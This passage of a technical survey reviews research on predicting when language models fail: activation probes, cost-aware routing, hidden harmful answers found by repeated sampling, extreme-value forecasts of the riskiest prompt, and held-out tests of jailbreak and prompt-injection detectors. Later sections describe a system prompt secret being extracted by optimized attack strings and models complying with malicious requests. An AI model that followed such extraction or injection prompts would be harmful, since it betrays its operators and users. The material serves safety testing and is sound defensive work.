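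The target model calculates $h$ from the prompt's text using its own weights, so $h$ contains no information about the prompt that the text lacks, but it can contain information about the model. A general-purpose embedding of "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" captures that the question is about geography. The target model's activations may also depend on how often its training data mentioned Hungerford. A text-only predictor would have to learn from the records, town by town, which places the model can locate.

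Probes require access to the model's activations, so only people who run the model themselves can use them. That includes the developer and anyone with a copy of an open model, but not the customers of a service that returns only text.

### Kadavath and colleagues' early version

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) trained language models to state the probability that they would answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. The method worked reasonably well on familiar kinds of question, but the probabilities were less well calibrated on new tasks. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) notes that the models were proprietary and the team released no code. Later teams have mostly trained a small probe on an open model and left the model itself unchanged.

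### Mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on the results of open models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. The mathematics questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and two American competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. The programming tasks came from LiveCodeBench. In mathematics, most probes predicted whether the most common of a model's five answers would be right, while in programming they predicted whether at least one of its five programs would work.

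The researchers compared the probes with two simple text-only predictors, one that used only the number of words in the question and one that used word frequencies, with more weight on words that are rare in the dataset. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on MATH, compared with 0.76 for word frequencies and 0.68 for length. On GSM8K, the probe had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for word frequencies and 0.59 for length.

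The probe's advantage was smaller on code. For a 3-billion-parameter programming model, the probe reached 0.91 and word frequencies 0.86. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, word frequencies did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. Neither baseline is strong, and one that used an embedding might have narrowed the gap further.

The AMC problems come with difficulty ratings based on students' results, so the researchers could test whether probes merely detect what people find hard. Probes trained to predict the human ratings achieved rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for probes trained to predict the models' own success rates. But for GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, at every reasoning level.

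### What longer reasoning does to the probe

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning level increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but made its failures harder to predict, with the linear probe's AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.64. However, the accuracy figures are for MATH alone, while the AUROC figures are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME. The results for the individual benchmarks show a different pattern.

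| Test set | Test questions | Probe, low reasoning | Probe, high reasoning | Word frequencies, low | Word frequencies, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.771 | 0.783 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.692 | 0.625 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.602 | 0.339 |

About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME, and the probe did not get worse on MATH. At the high reasoning level, the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME questions, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends entirely on where the probe ranked the two that the model failed.

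A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, had an average AUROC of 0.76 at high reasoning, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the activations still contain the signal, but no longer along a single direction. The evidence for this is very weak, because the same two questions account for the improvement. The nonlinear probe scored 0.858 on AIME, but on MATH and GSM8K, which have thousands of questions, it scored 0.823 and 0.610, lower than the linear probe on both.

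The AMC results are better evidence that reasoning makes failures harder to predict. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 at the low reasoning level to 0.735 at medium and 0.691 at high. The word-frequency predictor, which doesn't use activations, also got worse, so a change in the activations can't be the whole explanation. Extra reasoning may fix the failures that were easiest to foresee and leave those caused by a slip somewhere in a long solution, which hasn't happened yet at the end of the prompt.

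As the reasoning level rose, the rank correlation between the probe's estimates and the student difficulty ratings also fell, from about 0.65 to 0.45. Difficulty for students predicts a model's failures less well once the model can solve many of the problems that students find hard.

### Sending each question to a suitable model

An operator with several models can use their probes to choose one for each question. Lugoloobi and colleagues had five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the small version of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning levels. Their router picks the option $i$ with the highest value of

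$$\hat p_i(x) - \lambda c_i,$$

where $\hat p_i(x)$ is the predicted chance that option $i$ answers question $x$ correctly, $c_i$ is its average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much the operator cares about cost. This requires calibrated probabilities as well as good rankings, because the router compares the outputs of different probes. The researchers therefore calibrated each probe on validation data.

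On the 5,000 MATH test questions, the most accurate single option was GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning, which got 92.0% right for \$40.00. With $\lambda = 0.10$, the router got 92.1% right for \$12.56, almost 70% less. The router's total includes the cost of running every question through every model's input stage.

Most of this saving doesn't require a predictor. Using medium reasoning on every question would have cost \$11.78 and got 91.4% right. The router got 0.7 percentage points more right, or 35 questions, for slightly more money. A second experiment better isolates the probe's contribution. The system sent a question to Qwen2.5-Math-7B if the probe gave that model at least a 60% chance of success, and otherwise to GPT-OSS-20B with medium reasoning. This was as accurate as using medium reasoning on every question and cost 17% less.

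On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone got 94.5% right for \$0.43, while the router cost \$0.47 for the same accuracy. On AIME, the router matched the best option for about a third less money, but the test had only 30 questions.

Better predictions could save much more money. With perfect predictions of which models would solve each MATH question, a router would get 95.7% of the questions right at a cost of \$6.44. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the probes' reliability limits the savings more than the routing rule does.

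### From trivia to other kinds of question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested how well a probe works on new kinds of question. They ran six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA and built a simple probe for each. The probe's direction $w$ is the difference between the average activation vector for questions the model answered correctly and the average for questions it failed. A new question's score is its position along $w$, which can be used to rank questions but isn't a probability.

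They then applied the probe, without retraining, to questions about the country of a city, the birth year of a notable person, the winner of an Olympic event, simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") and GSM8K. They compared the probe with a text-only predictor, which used OpenAI embeddings and the same TriviaQA records, and with each model's stated confidence that it could answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

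| Test questions | Probe | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

With tens of thousands of records, the text-only predictor was slightly better on familiar questions than the one that used activations. The activations helped on new questions and when there were few records. About 160 questions were enough to find a usable direction in the activations, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of about 48,500.

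Judging by the highest and lowest scores, the probe's direction seems to reflect how familiar the subject of a question is, which would matter for cities and people as much as for trivia. Among Mistral 7B's correct birth years, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Wrong answers with high scores were often near misses, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" usually had very low scores.

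Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and mathematical correctness may depend on different directions. The result for simple arithmetic shows that numbers alone are not the obstacle. Unlike the other tests, GSM8K consists of problems that each need several steps. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did better than guessing, so the activations contain some information about success on these problems, but that information does not lie along the trivia direction.

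The GSM8K test in *No Answer Needed* provides only limited evidence about current models. The six models it tested solved 11% to 44% of the problems, while a general Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 69% in a single attempt in Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments. The prompts in *No Answer Needed* probably led the models to answer without writing out the steps. It is not known whether a trivia probe would also fail on models that do write them out.

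The cut-off often didn't carry over to other kinds of question, even where the ranking did. The researchers chose a cut-off on TriviaQA and used it to classify the other questions as likely successes or failures. Guessing apparently scores 50% on their accuracy measure, since the probes got almost exactly that on GSM8K, where most answers were failures. For Ministral 8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on city questions but an accuracy of 50%. Training on city questions raised the accuracy to 77%. For Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, training on arithmetic questions raised it from 52% to 94%. An operator who has to accept or reject each question would therefore need some graded answers to questions of the new kind to set a new cut-off.

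### Refusals, formats and wrong answers

A failure can also be an answer in the wrong format or a refusal of a harmless request. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict several such kinds of behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, using the vector of the last prompt token at layer 18 of 32. Their system makes a prediction only when the probe's confidence reaches a threshold, set to the lowest value at which at least 90% of the predictions on validation records were right.

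| Behaviour to predict | Share of prompts with a prediction | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a malicious request | 83% | over 90% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | over 15% and over 44% (two datasets) | over 90% |
| Following a JSON format | over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | at least 84% |

Ashok and May describe the 90% as a guarantee from conformal prediction, but conformal guarantees are averages over all prompts, not just those where the probe is confident. The system can also miss its target, as it did for JSON, at 84%.

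The strong result for malicious requests is for predicting refusals, which is different from predicting failures. The test mixed malicious and harmless prompts, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the malicious ones. Suppose a model refuses 920 of 1,000 malicious prompts and answers all of 1,000 harmless ones. A probe that predicts a refusal for every malicious prompt and no others is right in 96% of cases. It misses all 80 cases in which the model complied with a malicious request, which are the failures an operator most wants to foresee.

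The probes' accuracy at predicting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions was close to guessing. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognize it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives reason to doubt that this is the full explanation. It describes one set of probes that predicted which option a model would choose, often with more than 90% accuracy, and another that predicted the correct option. The second set was less accurate than the first but more accurate than the models' own answers, so the activations contained some knowledge that the models didn't use.

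The form of the probe may be part of the problem. With two options, a model fails if it chooses A when B is correct, or B when A is correct. A weighted sum can't represent this mismatch, because any weight that raises the predicted risk when the model will choose A does so whether or not A is correct. A better method might be to train one probe to predict the model's choice and another to predict the correct option, and flag questions where the predictions differ.

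Ashok and May also tested probes on datasets absent from training, but these probes predicted the model's final answer to multiple-choice and sentiment questions, not refusals, jailbreaks or format errors. When the probe was confident, the system returned its prediction and skipped the model's written explanation. On new datasets this saved 81% of the computation on average and reduced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. On datasets represented in training, which also included other tasks, it saved 65% with no average loss of accuracy. The probes therefore worked on new datasets of the same kind, but the experiment doesn't show whether they can predict failures on them.

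### From small open models to closed ones

These experiments changed the prompts but kept the same target model, whereas Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clotho*, kept the task and changed the model. They wanted to help software testers find failing inputs without labelling thousands of answers. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and eight tasks with fixed instructions, such as correcting spelling, repairing faulty JSON or adding up the odd numbers in a list.

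Instead of fitting a logistic regression, Clotho maps where the successes lie. It starts with about ten inputs that the model handles correctly and takes the activations two thirds of the way through the layers, compressed to a few dozen numbers or fewer. It fits a mixture of bell curves to these points, so that each curve can cover a separate cluster of successes. The score of a new input is

$$-\log f(h),$$

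where $f(h)$ is the density of successes around its activation vector. Inputs far from past successes get high scores, and Clotho treats them as likely failures.

The system also selects which inputs a person should label next. Half of each batch consists of inputs that could belong to several clusters, and the other half consists of those farthest from anything already labelled. After 500 labels per task, about 5% of the inputs on average, the AUROC on the rest was 0.716, compared with 0.655 for a version that used a single bell curve. Results ranged from 0.57 for labelling parts of speech with Mistral 7B to 0.91 for finding syntax errors with Gemma 2 9B.

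Yoon and colleagues then used the scores from the small models to rank inputs for GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose activations were not available. On average, these models failed on 42.5 of the 100 highest-scoring inputs, compared with 18.7 of 100 chosen at random, a lift of about 2.3. The ranking used no labelled answers from the closed models.

Some combinations worked much better than others. In spelling correction, the first 500 inputs in the order based on Gemma 2 9B contained 187 failures of Claude Haiku, compared with 59 in 500 random inputs. In JSON repair, the order based on Mistral 7B was worse than random for GPT-4o mini, with 8 failures compared with 15. A tester can't know in advance which small model will be a good substitute, so they still need some answers from the closed model to check their choice.

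For a closed model, these scores come from small models' activations, not the target model's internal state, so they can capture only difficulty that the models share. A text embedding might capture that too. Yoon and colleagues compared the transferred rankings only with a random order, so it is unclear how much the activations contribute.

The researchers did not test the scores on new tasks, and an exploratory plot suggests that predicting failures there would be harder. Failed spelling corrections lay clearly apart from successful ones in a map based on successful spelling corrections, but the two groups overlapped much more in a map based on successful classifications of news topics. The plot covers only one pair of tasks in a few dimensions, but it led the researchers to build a separate predictor for each task.

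### Why the results on transfer differ

| Study | What changed after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | From trivia to cities, people and simple arithmetic | Average AUROC 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | From trivia to multi-step word problems | Average AUROC 0.56 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | From MATH to GSM8K | Average AUROC 0.69 |
| Ashok and May | New datasets for the same kind of task | 81% less computation, 2.3 points less accurate |
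| Yoon and colleagues | Same task, closed model | 42.5 failures in the top 100, against 18.7 at random |

The type of failure explains part of the pattern. When a model finishes reading a factual question, it has probably already retrieved much of what it can about the subject, but after reading a multi-step problem it still has most of the work to do. Failures in mathematics can still be predicted, since probes trained on MATH reached about 0.85 on other MATH problems, even for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning level. The trivia probe fails on GSM8K mainly because what it learned from trivia doesn't transfer to mathematics.

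Nobody has a good measure of how much new questions differ from the ones a probe was trained on. Simple arithmetic seems about as different from trivia as word problems are, yet the probe trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well. Difference in topic is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will work on new questions. The number of steps a question requires may matter more.

The variety of the training questions also matters. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on one mathematics dataset and tested them on another, using five models, one of them at three reasoning levels. Probes trained on MATH had an average AUROC of 0.69 on GSM8K, 0.03 less than probes trained on GSM8K itself. Probes trained on GSM8K averaged 0.69 on MATH, 0.15 less than the 0.83 for probes trained on MATH itself. A likely reason is that MATH covers a wider range of subjects and difficulty. *No Answer Needed*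 also found that TriviaQA was the best training set, while directions learned from narrower sets were mostly unrelated to one another. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer between domains, such as from mathematics to code, which they list as a limitation.

Differences in test design make some results look further apart than they are. The AUROC in *No Answer Needed* covers every question, including those on which the probe has low confidence. Ashok and May count only their probe's high-confidence predictions, which in one case covered just over 15% of prompts. Even a mediocre predictor can be very accurate on its easiest cases. The invented predictor in the accuracy-rejection example had an AUROC of 0.70, yet 92% of the questions in its safest quarter were successes. A probe can therefore be 90% accurate on a small, selected share of prompts even if its AUROC is no better than those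 Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found on factual questions.

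## Experiments on rare failures and repeated sampling

Most of the predictors described so far had many failures to learn from, because their target models got a sizeable share of questions wrong. Safety-trained models usually give harmful answers much less often, so many prompts that can produce one still look safe in the training data after a few samples per prompt.

### What a clean record rules out

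Suppose a model answers a prompt $N$ times without failing. The 95% upper limit is the failure probability at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting $(1-p)^N$ equal to 0.05 gives

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N},$$

which is close to $3/N$ when $N$ is large.

| Answers without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
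| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Most prompts with no recorded failures are far safer than this worst-case limit allows. In the AIR-Bench study, Broadwater and Broadwater found 4,923 prompts that Qwen 2.5 7B answered five times without a failure. When they sampled 150 new answers to each one, 84% of the prompts still produced no failures.

Pooling these prompts does not give a valid tighter limit, because the researchers selected them for having no failures. Five clean answers to each of 4,923 prompts make 24,615 clean answers, so the rule of three would put the failure rate below $3/24{,}615$, or about 0.012%. In the new run, 790 of the 4,923 prompts failed at least once, so at least 790 of 738,450 answers were failures. That is a rate of at least 0.107%, almost nine times the pooled limit.

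### Searching for hidden failures

Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether a predictor can find the prompts that fail only under repeated sampling. They excluded every prompt that had already failed, then used the XGBoost classifier described earlier, trained on five answers per prompt, to rank the rest by predicted risk. They checked the ranking against a separate run of 150 answers per prompt, which they had not used in training.

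The five-answer run was enough to measure the overall failure rate, which hardly changed in the long run. The long run mainly increased the number of prompts seen to fail at least once, from 771 to 1,554 for Qwen and from 84 to 290 for Gemma. Of the prompts that failed in the long run, 51% for Qwen and 74% for Gemma had no failures in the five-answer run. Gemma's predictor was trained on only about 180 failed answers, with more than a thousand candidate features.

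| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with five clean answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Share of these that failed in 150 new answers | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Share that failed in the riskiest tenth | 40.8% (201 of 493) | 7.1% (40 of 561) |
| Lift | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| 95% interval for the lift | 2.30 to 2.81 | 1.34 to 2.36 |

All the ranked prompts had the same record of five clean answers, so the predictor's ranking clearly reflects information beyond that record. The ranking was still far from perfect, since a perfect one would have had a lift of 6.2 for Qwen and 10 for Gemma. Of the hidden failures, 589 of Qwen's 790 and 174 of Gemma's 214 were outside the tenth of prompts ranked riskiest, so a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat prompts with the same intent as independent and leave out the variation from retraining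 the classifier.

### Simpler ways to find them

A tester can get much of the result without a trained classifier by ranking each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar prompts that have already failed. Broadwater and Broadwater excluded prompts with the same intent from this comparison, as they did with the classifier.

| Ranking method | Lift for Qwen | Lift for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
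| XGBoost, embeddings and text measurements | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| XGBoost, text measurements only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| XGBoost, embeddings only | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| Similarity to five known failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression, embeddings and text measurements | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |

For Qwen, XGBoost found 201 hidden failures, and searching by similarity to known failures found 190. For Gemma, the counts were 40 and 36, and taking the longest prompts first found 35. Broadwater and Broadwater didn't test these differences for significance, and such small gaps could easily be due to chance. The table suggests that hidden failures tend to lie near known ones in embedding space, which would explain why methods that compare neighbouring prompts do almost as well as XGBoost. The usefulness of length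 and the other text measurements depends heavily on the model.

A tester could instead skip the ranking and spread the extra samples evenly. Checking the tenth of prompts ranked riskiest for Qwen took $493 \times 150 = 73{,}950$ answers, enough for 15 more answers to each of the 4,923 prompts. Those answers exposed 25.4% of the hidden failures. Fifteen answers have a 26% chance of exposing a prompt that fails 2% of the time and a 54% chance of exposing one that fails 5% of the time. If many of the hidden failures occur more than 2% of the time, even sampling could do at least as well as the predictor. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their ranking only with other ways of picking a tenth of the prompts, but they could test even sampling with 15 of the 150 answers they already have for each prompt.

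The judge's mistakes are another reason for caution. It agreed with a human on only 80% of answers, and a prompt counts as a hidden failure if the judge flags just one of 150 answers. Random mistakes can't explain most of the flags. If the judge flagged even 0.3% of good answers at random, it would flag at least one answer for 36% of harmless prompts, but it flagged at least one for only 27% of all prompts with Qwen and 5% with Gemma. The human still disagreed with about a fifth of the flags, so the mistakes probably fall on particular kinds of prompt. A classifier trained on the same judge's labels can learn to predict those mistakes, which may account for some of the lift.

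A smaller test used the 313 harmful requests in another benchmark, StrongREJECT, with 25 answers to each from Qwen. Without a safety instruction, 277 requests had no failures in their first five answers, but 21 of these requests failed in a later answer. The tenth of requests predicted to be riskiest contained three of the 21, compared with about two expected in a random tenth. With the safety instruction, only two requests failed after five answers without a failure, and the riskiest tenth contained one of them. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

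Broadwater and Broadwater trained and tested each predictor on prompts from the same benchmark, so these lifts may not carry over to prompts outside it. The scores rank prompts but are not calibrated probabilities.

### Failures that cluster on one detail

A predictor can learn rare failures from little data if they share a recognizable feature. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in school mathematics problems that language models almost always solve. They turned nine GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers and generated about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on every version, took a majority vote over several answers, and counted a wrong vote as a failure.

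In the clearest cases, more than 80% of a model's failures on a template involved a single value. On a template about how many balls of a certain colour a juggler has, 82% of GPT-OSS's failures occurred when the fraction was 2/7. In one of these failures, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12, which is one seventh. On a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio contained exactly one cup of water. The model then tended to convert cups into teaspoons, although this was unnecessary. On another template, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when the area was 35, and the model repeatedly miscalculated $35 \times 43$.

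Majority voting makes the clusters sharper. Suppose a model's wrong answers to a prompt are all the same and, as in this study, a tie counts as a failure. A vote among 16 answers then fails about 7% of the time if single answers are wrong 30% of the time, and about 97% of the time if they are wrong 70% of the time. Voting therefore removes most occasional errors and leaves the inputs that the model consistently gets wrong. An operator who uses only one answer per prompt can expect more scattered failures, which are harder to predict.

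Kim and colleagues used the clusters to measure failure rates with fewer samples. Their program uses the cross-entropy method. It first draws template values uniformly and records which ones occur in failures. It then makes those values slightly more likely and draws again, for ten rounds. Importance weights correct the final estimate for the uneven sampling.

The largest saving was for Gemini on the template with the area of 35. With 16 votes per problem, the program needed 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. With four votes it saved almost nothing. For Qwen with 16 votes, the program needed about 1.2 to 17 times fewer problems, depending on the template. On one template, Gemini had a comparatively high failure rate of 2.6%, and its failures were so spread out that the method gave no benefit.

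These clusters suggest that some rare failures should be learnable. Suppose a model fails on 0.03% of problems, and one of 20 equally common values of some feature accounts for 81% of the failures. The model then fails on 0.49% of problems with that value, 16 times the average, and on 0.006% of the others. A few dozen failures would be enough to notice the pattern, but collecting 30 by uniform sampling would take about 100,000 problems, so the main difficulty is finding the failures.

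But a predictor can use the pattern only if its features capture it. Kim and colleagues wrote the templates and specified which numbers could vary. A predictor for ordinary prompts gets free text, and changing 2/7 to 3/7 barely changes an embedding. Kim and colleagues also identified risky values separately for each model and template, so their experiments don't show whether GPT-OSS fails more often with 2/7 in other problems, which matters for predicting failures on new prompts.

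### Forecasting the riskiest prompt in a larger population

A developer preparing a release may instead want to know how risky the worst prompt will be once users have sent 100,000 prompts. This risk is a property of the population of prompts, and an estimate of it can be useful even if nobody knows which prompt will be the worst. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small sample.

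They begin with the failure probability $p_i$ of each of $m$ sampled prompts and convert it to a score,

$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i),$$

which rises with $p_i$ and spreads out very small probabilities. Next, they take the ten highest scores and estimate what share $S$ of all prompts would score at least as high. In a sample of 1,000, that is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth highest. They then fit the straight line

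$$\log S = a\psi + b.$$

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, gives some reason to expect a straight line here. For many distributions, the chance of exceeding a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises. Setting $S = 1/n$ and solving for the score gives a forecast for the riskiest of $n$ prompts, $\psi = -(\log n + b)/a$, which corresponds to a failure probability of $e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

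In this invented example, a tester has sampled 1,000 prompts, and the score rises by 0.5 whenever the population becomes ten times larger.

| Population | Score exceeded by one prompt in the population | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 prompts | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 prompts (forecast) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 prompts (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |

The 6.6% is a forecast for roughly the riskiest prompt among 100,000, not an estimate for any particular prompt. Most prompts in the same population would have failure probabilities far below 0.0005%. An operator who wants to know which prompt to block still needs a predictor.

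In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. Sampling can't measure the tiny probabilities involved, so Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the target model would write one specific harmful sentence, ignoring other harmful answers. They did this by multiplying the probabilities the model assigned to each successive word in the sentence.

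The experiments used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with samples of 100 prompts to 1.3 with samples of 1,000.

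The same fitted line can forecast how likely a population is to produce at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once. That probability is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

and it can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts each fail once in 20,000 attempts, a failure is more than 99% likely. For this quantity the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude with a sample of 1,000 prompts, about half that of the bell-curve baseline.

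Testers can estimate a prompt's failure probability by repeated sampling instead of calculating it from a specific sentence, but prompts with no observed failures are again a problem. Such a prompt has an estimated probability of zero and therefore a score of minus infinity, so the tester needs at least ten prompts that have failed at least once. Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 500 where fewer than ten prompts had failed. They counted an answer as a failure if it contained a keyword from the harmful instructions. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, partly because a probability estimated from 100 answers can't be between zero and 1%, which leaves less room for errors of many orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest prompt would fail more than half the time.

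In all these tests, the sample and the larger population came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. The populations were also at most about a thousand times as large as the samples, while a popular service receives billions of prompts.

### Why these forecasts are often too high

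*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proves that this kind of forecast tends to be too high even when the true relation is a straight line. The ten highest scores vary by chance, but the fitting method treats them as exact. This makes the fitted line too flat on average, so it reaches small values of $S$ only at scores that are too high.

The upward bias grows with the distance of the extrapolation. In the invented example, extrapolating from 1,000 to 100,000 prompts would typically give a forecast near 18%, when the riskiest prompt actually fails about 9% of the time. The riskiest prompt's failure rate is typically above the 6.6% in the table because, on average, one prompt in 100,000 exceeds that value, and sometimes several do. An upward bias is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only 34% of the time,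 whereas a perfect estimate of the kind of threshold in the table would fall below the actual maximum 63% of the time.

A forecast that is somewhat too high is safer than one that is too low. The bias depends on what the tester measures. Schwarzer and Niekum computed several scores on real user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used samples of 5,000 prompts to forecast the maximum among 50,000. The forecast was much too high for the output of a toxicity classifier, which has a ceiling that a straight line eventually passes. It was too low for one measure of how improbable the text was. A tester therefore can't assume that a straight line will give accurate forecasts for a new kind of failure.

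### When a kind of failure is missing from the sample

The forecast can be far too low if the sample lacks an entire kind of risky prompt. Suppose this kind makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the population. The chance that none appears among the $m$ sampled prompts but at least one appears among $n$ later prompts is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\,[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n].$$

If a rare kind of prompt makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The ten highest scores in the sample then come from other kinds of prompt, although about ten of the rare prompts will arrive in a later population of 100,000 and may fail almost every time. A sample needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. With only a few in the sample, the forecast is unstable because it depends strongly on how many happened to be there.

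The cross-entropy method has a similar weakness, because it can concentrate its samples only on kinds of failure it has already drawn. It still draws some samples from the uniform distribution, and these can eventually include a kind it has missed, but until then the estimated failure rate will usually be too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to demonstrate the problem. They put a secret word in the system prompt, told the model never to reveal it, and calculated the probability that each user prompt would make the model reveal it immediately. About 0.3% of the prompts contained a string of text that software had optimized to extract the word. The forecast used 44 prompts and the test covered 891 others, so roughly 80% of the time the test included at least one of these attacks when the forecast had used none. In an illustration with a simpler set of prompts,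 the forecast probability for the riskiest prompt was 35%, while the actual probability was 93%.

Recalibrating the forecasts only partly solves the problem. If past forecasts were always too low by a similar amount, a tester can raise new ones by that amount. But two populations can produce the same sample, and so the same forecast, even when only one of them contains the kind of prompt missing from the sample. Any correction based on the forecast alone would be the same for both populations.

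Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model itself to make its failures easier to forecast. The training reduced the gap between the forecast and actual risk of the riskiest prompts. In its simplest form, it made the model more predictable by making it fail more. In their illustration, the forecast and actual risk were both 98% after training. They therefore blocked any change that would reduce the gap by making a prompt riskier.

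With this restriction, the typical error for the riskiest prompt fell from a factor of about 57 to about 1.8 on secret words not used in training. The probability of revealing the word also became negligible. Ordinary training against revealing the word was equally safe, but it left larger forecast errors and changed the model's behaviour on everyday prompts far more. Forecasts improved much less for the larger Qwen3-8B, where the typical error fell from a factor of about 12 to about 9 in three runs. Training and testing used the same kind of attack, so the experiment doesn't show whether the forecasts would hold for other kinds.

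## Tests that hold out whole datasets

A predictor trained and tested on a single benchmark, like Broadwater and Broadwater's, may do worse on prompts from other sources. Randomly splitting a pool of several datasets doesn't reveal this, because the training and test sets contain the same sources and a classifier can score well just by recognizing which source a prompt came from.

### How a random split rewards recognizing the source

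Suppose a researcher wants to detect malicious prompts and combines 1,000 attacks from a hacking contest with 1,000 ordinary office emails. The researcher trains a classifier on a random half of the 2,000 prompts and tests it on the other half. If nearly every email opens with a greeting and no attack does, a classifier that detects only greetings will have an AUROC close to 1. But it would pass an attack that opens with "Dear Anna" and flag a question about soup recipes if the question had no greeting.

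A held-out-dataset test removes this advantage. The researcher withholds one dataset, trains a classifier on all the others, and tests it on the withheld one. Repeating this for each of $K$ datasets requires training $K$ classifiers, and every prompt is scored by a classifier trained only on the other datasets.

### Eighteen datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity, reports both kinds of test on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email). Six datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless ones, including emails from the energy company Enron. Fomin merged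 two similar datasets for the tests, leaving 17.

The classifiers were probes, trained by logistic regression on a language model's activations at the end of the prompt. They looked nearly perfect in ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts.

| Model that supplied the activations | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
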